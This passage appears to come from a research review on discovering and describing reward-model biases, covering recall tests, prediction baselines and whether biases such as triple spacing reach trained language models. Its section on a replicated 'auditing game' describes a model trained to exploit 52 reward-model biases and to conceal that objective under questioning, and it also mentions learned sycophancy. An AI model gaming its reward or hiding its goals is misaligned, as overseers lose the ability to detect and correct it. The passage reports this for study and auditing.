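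The experiment varied how common an attribute was by using different combinations of attribute and prompt topic. The proposer missed attributes more often when they were rare or nearly universal, as one would expect, because it then had few responses with the attribute, or few without it, to compare. Each data point comes from only ten trials, so ten successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, and five successes with a rate between 24% and 76%.

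The three planted attributes were also easy to guess, so the proposer might mention them whatever the scores were. There was no control run with the bonus set to zero. If the proposer suggested "Sure" in six of ten trials without the bonus, suggesting it in seven of ten trials with the bonus would be weak evidence that it had found the bias.

The recall test also covers only the first step of the search. Seven of the ten biases that Wang and colleagues confirmed appear in at most 6% of the unedited responses, and the proposer does badly on biases this rare. Later rounds of variation probably found some of them, as they did with triple spacing. The full search may therefore find rare biases more often than the test suggests, but measuring this would require planting a rare bias and running all five rounds.

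Thirteen of the 20 topics yielded no candidates for the final test. They include medical advice, emotional support, school mathematics, creative writing and dream interpretation. A developer would probably care more about a bias in medical advice than one in ideas for TikTok videos, so it matters whether an empty result means there was nothing to find.

The search probably missed a bias on at least seven of the topics where it found nothing. Triple spacing raises the average score on 13 of the 20 topics. Only seven topics yielded candidates, and triple spacing lowers the score on one of those, Python debugging, so the search found nothing on at least seven of the 13. Some of the effects are small, but the judge almost never preferred triple-spaced text on political questions, and it would presumably rarely prefer it on other topics.

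Strict filtering also explains some of the empty results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the Bonferroni correction in their validation step may be too conservative, but they considered eliminating false positives more important.

Running the search twice would give a rough estimate of how many biases it misses. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations: they mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in the next. If each run found ten biases and four appeared in both, the estimated total would be 10 × 10 / 4 = 25. The true number would probably be higher, because both runs tend to find the same easy ones. Researchers would also need a rule for when two sentences describe the same bias, perhaps based on the sentence similarities that Wang and colleagues use in their diversity-adjusted bias strength.

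### Prediction, with and without the description

A good description should help someone predict which of two new responses the reward model will score higher. The obvious measure is the accuracy of a judge that has read the description. But a capable judge and a decent reward model agree on many pairs anyway, because both prefer correct and clear answers. The proper baseline is the same judge without the description:

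lift = accuracy with the description − accuracy without it

Both figures should come from pairs that nobody used to write the description. If a judge predicts 70% of choices unaided and 76% with a rubric, the rubric has added six points. Published results report this baseline only some of the time:

| Source and labels to predict | With description | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues, original human labels | About the same as without | About the same as with |
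| Findeis and colleagues, reversed labels, 65 test pairs | 66% | 27% |
| Findeis and colleagues, reversed labels, 324 test pairs | 61% | 34% |
| Sodhi and colleagues, reward model for Population A | About 76% | Not reported |
| *RewardExplainer*, FsfairX reward model | 92% | Not reported |

The constitutions that Findeis and colleagues generated barely improved the judge's score on the original labels. The principles may still be true, but the judge already followed them without being given the constitutions. On the reversed labels, the constitutions raised the score by 39 points in the small experiment and 27 in the larger one.

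Even that result should be compared with a tougher baseline. If a judge agrees with the reversed labels 27% of the time, reversing its choices would raise agreement to about 73%. In the larger experiment, agreement would rise to 66%. Both figures are higher than the results with a constitution, so "pick the response you like less" might have been a better description than a list of principles. Findeis and colleagues did include a reversed judge as a baseline, and they point out that it does well on some datasets but can't adapt to others. They also tested artificial preferences on which a judge should have no opinion, such as cats over dogs or lemon ice cream over raspberry. The constitutions improved agreement there too, which neither a judge's existing views nor their opposites could explain.

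The missing baseline matters most for Sodhi and colleagues, whose rubrics describe reward models for ordinary chat, where a judge could guess many preferences unaided. The 92% for *RewardExplainer* may also be inflated by explanations that reveal which response won. This measure does little to separate explanations that pass the edit tests from those that don't. GPT‑4o's explanations and the fixed attributes both score about 74.5% on it, although 36% of GPT‑4o's explanations pass both tests and only 21% of the fixed attributes do.

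Overall prediction accuracy barely reflects how well a description captures a rare bias. Suppose that ten pairs in a thousand differ in triple spacing. Without a description, a judge predicts 700 choices correctly, including only one of those ten. After reading about triple spacing, it gets eight of the ten right. Its accuracy on those pairs rises from 10% to 80%, but its overall accuracy rises only from 70.0% to 70.7%.

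Researchers should therefore also report the lift on pairs that differ in the attribute. Descriptions of biases can improve predictions most on these pairs, because a high R(A) and a low J(A) usually mean that the reward model and the judge prefer opposite responses. Across the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues built to differ in one of five suspected biases, the reward models went against the human majority 39.4% of the time, so predictions based on human preferences alone would have been wrong equally often.

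A description is already doing well if it predicts a reward model's rankings as accurately as another reward model does. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 written criteria and built a reward from a weighted sum of scores on 89 of them. They compared its rankings with those of ordinary reward models. On prompts where helpfulness conflicts with safety, two of their three versions agreed with the ordinary reward models about as often as those models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower on their other tasks.

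### Whether the bias reaches the language model

A developer usually cares about a bias because of how it might affect the language model. The direct way to measure this effect is to train a language model against the reward model and see whether the attribute becomes more common than in a control without the bias. Wang and colleagues did not do this, and they warn that a language model may never learn some of the biases they found, because its own responses may look nothing like the edited ones.

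If an attribute adds Δ points to any response's reward and nothing else differs, perfectly optimising a training objective with a drift penalty β multiplies the attribute's odds by e^(Δ/β). For example, praising a conspiracy theorist's vigilance adds 0.56 points and occurs in 33% of ordinary responses about conspiracy theories. With β = 0.1, its odds would rise about 270-fold, and more than 99% of responses on the topic would contain it.

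Triple spacing adds 1.16 points, which would multiply its odds by about 109,000. But if only one response in a billion had triple spaces initially, the final rate would still be about one in 9,000. Real training would probably raise the rate even less, since a run that sampled a million responses would have about a one in 1,000 chance of producing even one triple-spaced response to reward. The weaker bias is therefore more urgent to fix. Wang and colleagues still think the others are worth knowing about, because it is hard to predict whether or when they will appear during training.

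Gaebler and colleagues followed a bias from the preference labels to the trained language model. In their task, a model recommended one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They varied only the person's name and pronouns. They changed a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical job, and trained ordinary reward models on the result. Each reward model picked the best response to every prompt from a fixed set, and the researchers fine-tuned language models on those picks. As the labels became more biased, the language models more often recommended stereotypical jobs and also stereotypical films, although the biased labels did not cover films.

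These conditions favoured transfer, because a choice between two jobs makes both answers easy to sample. The researchers also selected from existing responses instead of using reinforcement learning, which might produce stronger or different effects.

Training with rewards built from written criteria barely changed the share of stereotypical recommendations. One criterion measures whether a response treats comparable people differently, but it can't represent which gender benefits, so the reward could learn little of the stereotype. These criteria described the biased labels less completely than an ordinary reward model would, which made them safer to train on.

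A reward can affect responses to prompts it was never applied to, so developers can't tell how far its effects will spread just from knowing which prompts it applies to. OpenAI applied a reward that favored mentions of goblins only when the prompt asked for the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI attributes this to later training that reused responses that mentioned goblins. GPT‑5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT‑5.4 did.

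A property can also spread when the reward model doesn't favour it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tests reward models for a preference for the word "AI", using 1,000 prompts and pairs of responses with similar content. One reward model gave responses containing the word an average of 5.84 points, compared with 5.23 for responses without it, and preferred them in 76.9% of pairs. Four other reward models, including SARM, more often preferred the response without the word, so by the usual test they have no bias towards it. Yet if a language model's better responses happened to mention AI more often, selecting the highest-scoring responses would still make the word more common, as with the safety warnings in the limescale example. A forecast about the language model based on an accurate description of the reward model would then be wrong.

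Descriptions are also useful if they help developers fix problems. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted their written criteria to the preferences of Gemma, a Google language model, sycophancy got a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. They could see this weight and change it. With a larger penalty for sycophancy, the trained model's rating of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for kinds of text left out of training. Some of the effect remained, partly because the grader sometimes scored sycophancy wrongly. But the written criteria are the reward in this system, so changing a weight directly changes the training signal, whereas editing a description of a separate reward model doesn't change that model.

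### Models trained on written lists of biases

Researchers at Anthropic have trained language models to exploit reward model biases chosen in advance by the researchers. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated an earlier Anthropic study in which four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on artificial documents describing 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, numbers with needless decimal places or responses that end with film recommendations.

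They then sampled several responses to each prompt and counted how many of the biases each response exploited. They used DPO to train the model to prefer the responses with the highest counts over those with the lowest. They kept five biases out of this stage by removing every example where any of them applied. Finally, they trained the model to conceal what it was doing.

After DPO, the model also exploited the five held-out biases more often, although it had encountered them only in written descriptions and no training pair had rewarded them. Models trained only to imitate the high-scoring responses did not generalise this way. A written description of a bias can therefore influence a language model's behaviour without any reward for that bias, at least when training rewards other biases on the same list. This gives developers a reason to keep lists of real biases out of training data.

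The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a language model would pick up biases like triple spacing from a reward model. It involved no reward model with the listed preferences, since a classifier counted the biases. The researchers also built the training pairs from responses they had prompted to contain the biases, which removed the obstacle Wang and colleagues worry about.

Planted biases let researchers test discovery methods against known answers, but this set would favour both kinds of search. Every bias began as a sentence, so the set can't test whether a search for sentences misses preferences that words can't capture. A search for features would have an advantage too. Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that was active when the model cited country populations, added decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. The model had learned all these habits from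 the same documents, which may be why they share a feature. Biases that a reward model learns separately from millions of comparisons probably have less in common. The shared feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers are unsure whether it would have helped a team of auditors.

The test is too hard in one respect. After being trained to conceal its objective, the model almost never admitted it, even under persistent questioning. This difficulty hardly applies to black-box searches of reward models, because a reward model only returns a score and cannot hide its preferences from someone who edits the text.

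A fairer test would plant biases in a reward model by changing some of its training labels, as Zhang and colleagues did when they rewarded bold text in 0.7% of pairs. The biases should range from common to rare, and some should be patterns with no convenient name, such as the goblin family without the frogs. The test should also include reward models with no planted biases, to measure how often each search reports a bias that isn't there.

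### Conflicts between the standards

Even with such a test, no description is likely to be best by every standard, because improving it by one standard can make it worse by another.

| Standard | Measure | What it rules out | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effect | R(A) on edited pairs | Properties that only accompany high scores | With prediction: such properties can still help predict choices between unedited responses |
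| Disapproval | J(A) below 0.5 | Preferences that the judge shares | With usefulness: "Hope this helps!" passes as harmless in single pairs but could end up in every response |
| Generality | Effects just inside and just outside the description | Sentences that are too narrow or too broad | With causal effect: broader attributes need larger edits, which change more besides |
| Completeness | Share of planted biases found, or overlap between two runs | Lists that omit important biases | With causal effect: strict significance tests discard real biases along with false ones |
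| Prediction | Lift over the same judge without the description | Sentences that add nothing to the judge's own guesses | With completeness: rare biases barely change overall accuracy, so a search for accuracy drops them |
| Usefulness | Change in the trained language model | Preferences that training never brings out | With completeness: a search limited to text that the language model already writes would miss triple spacing |
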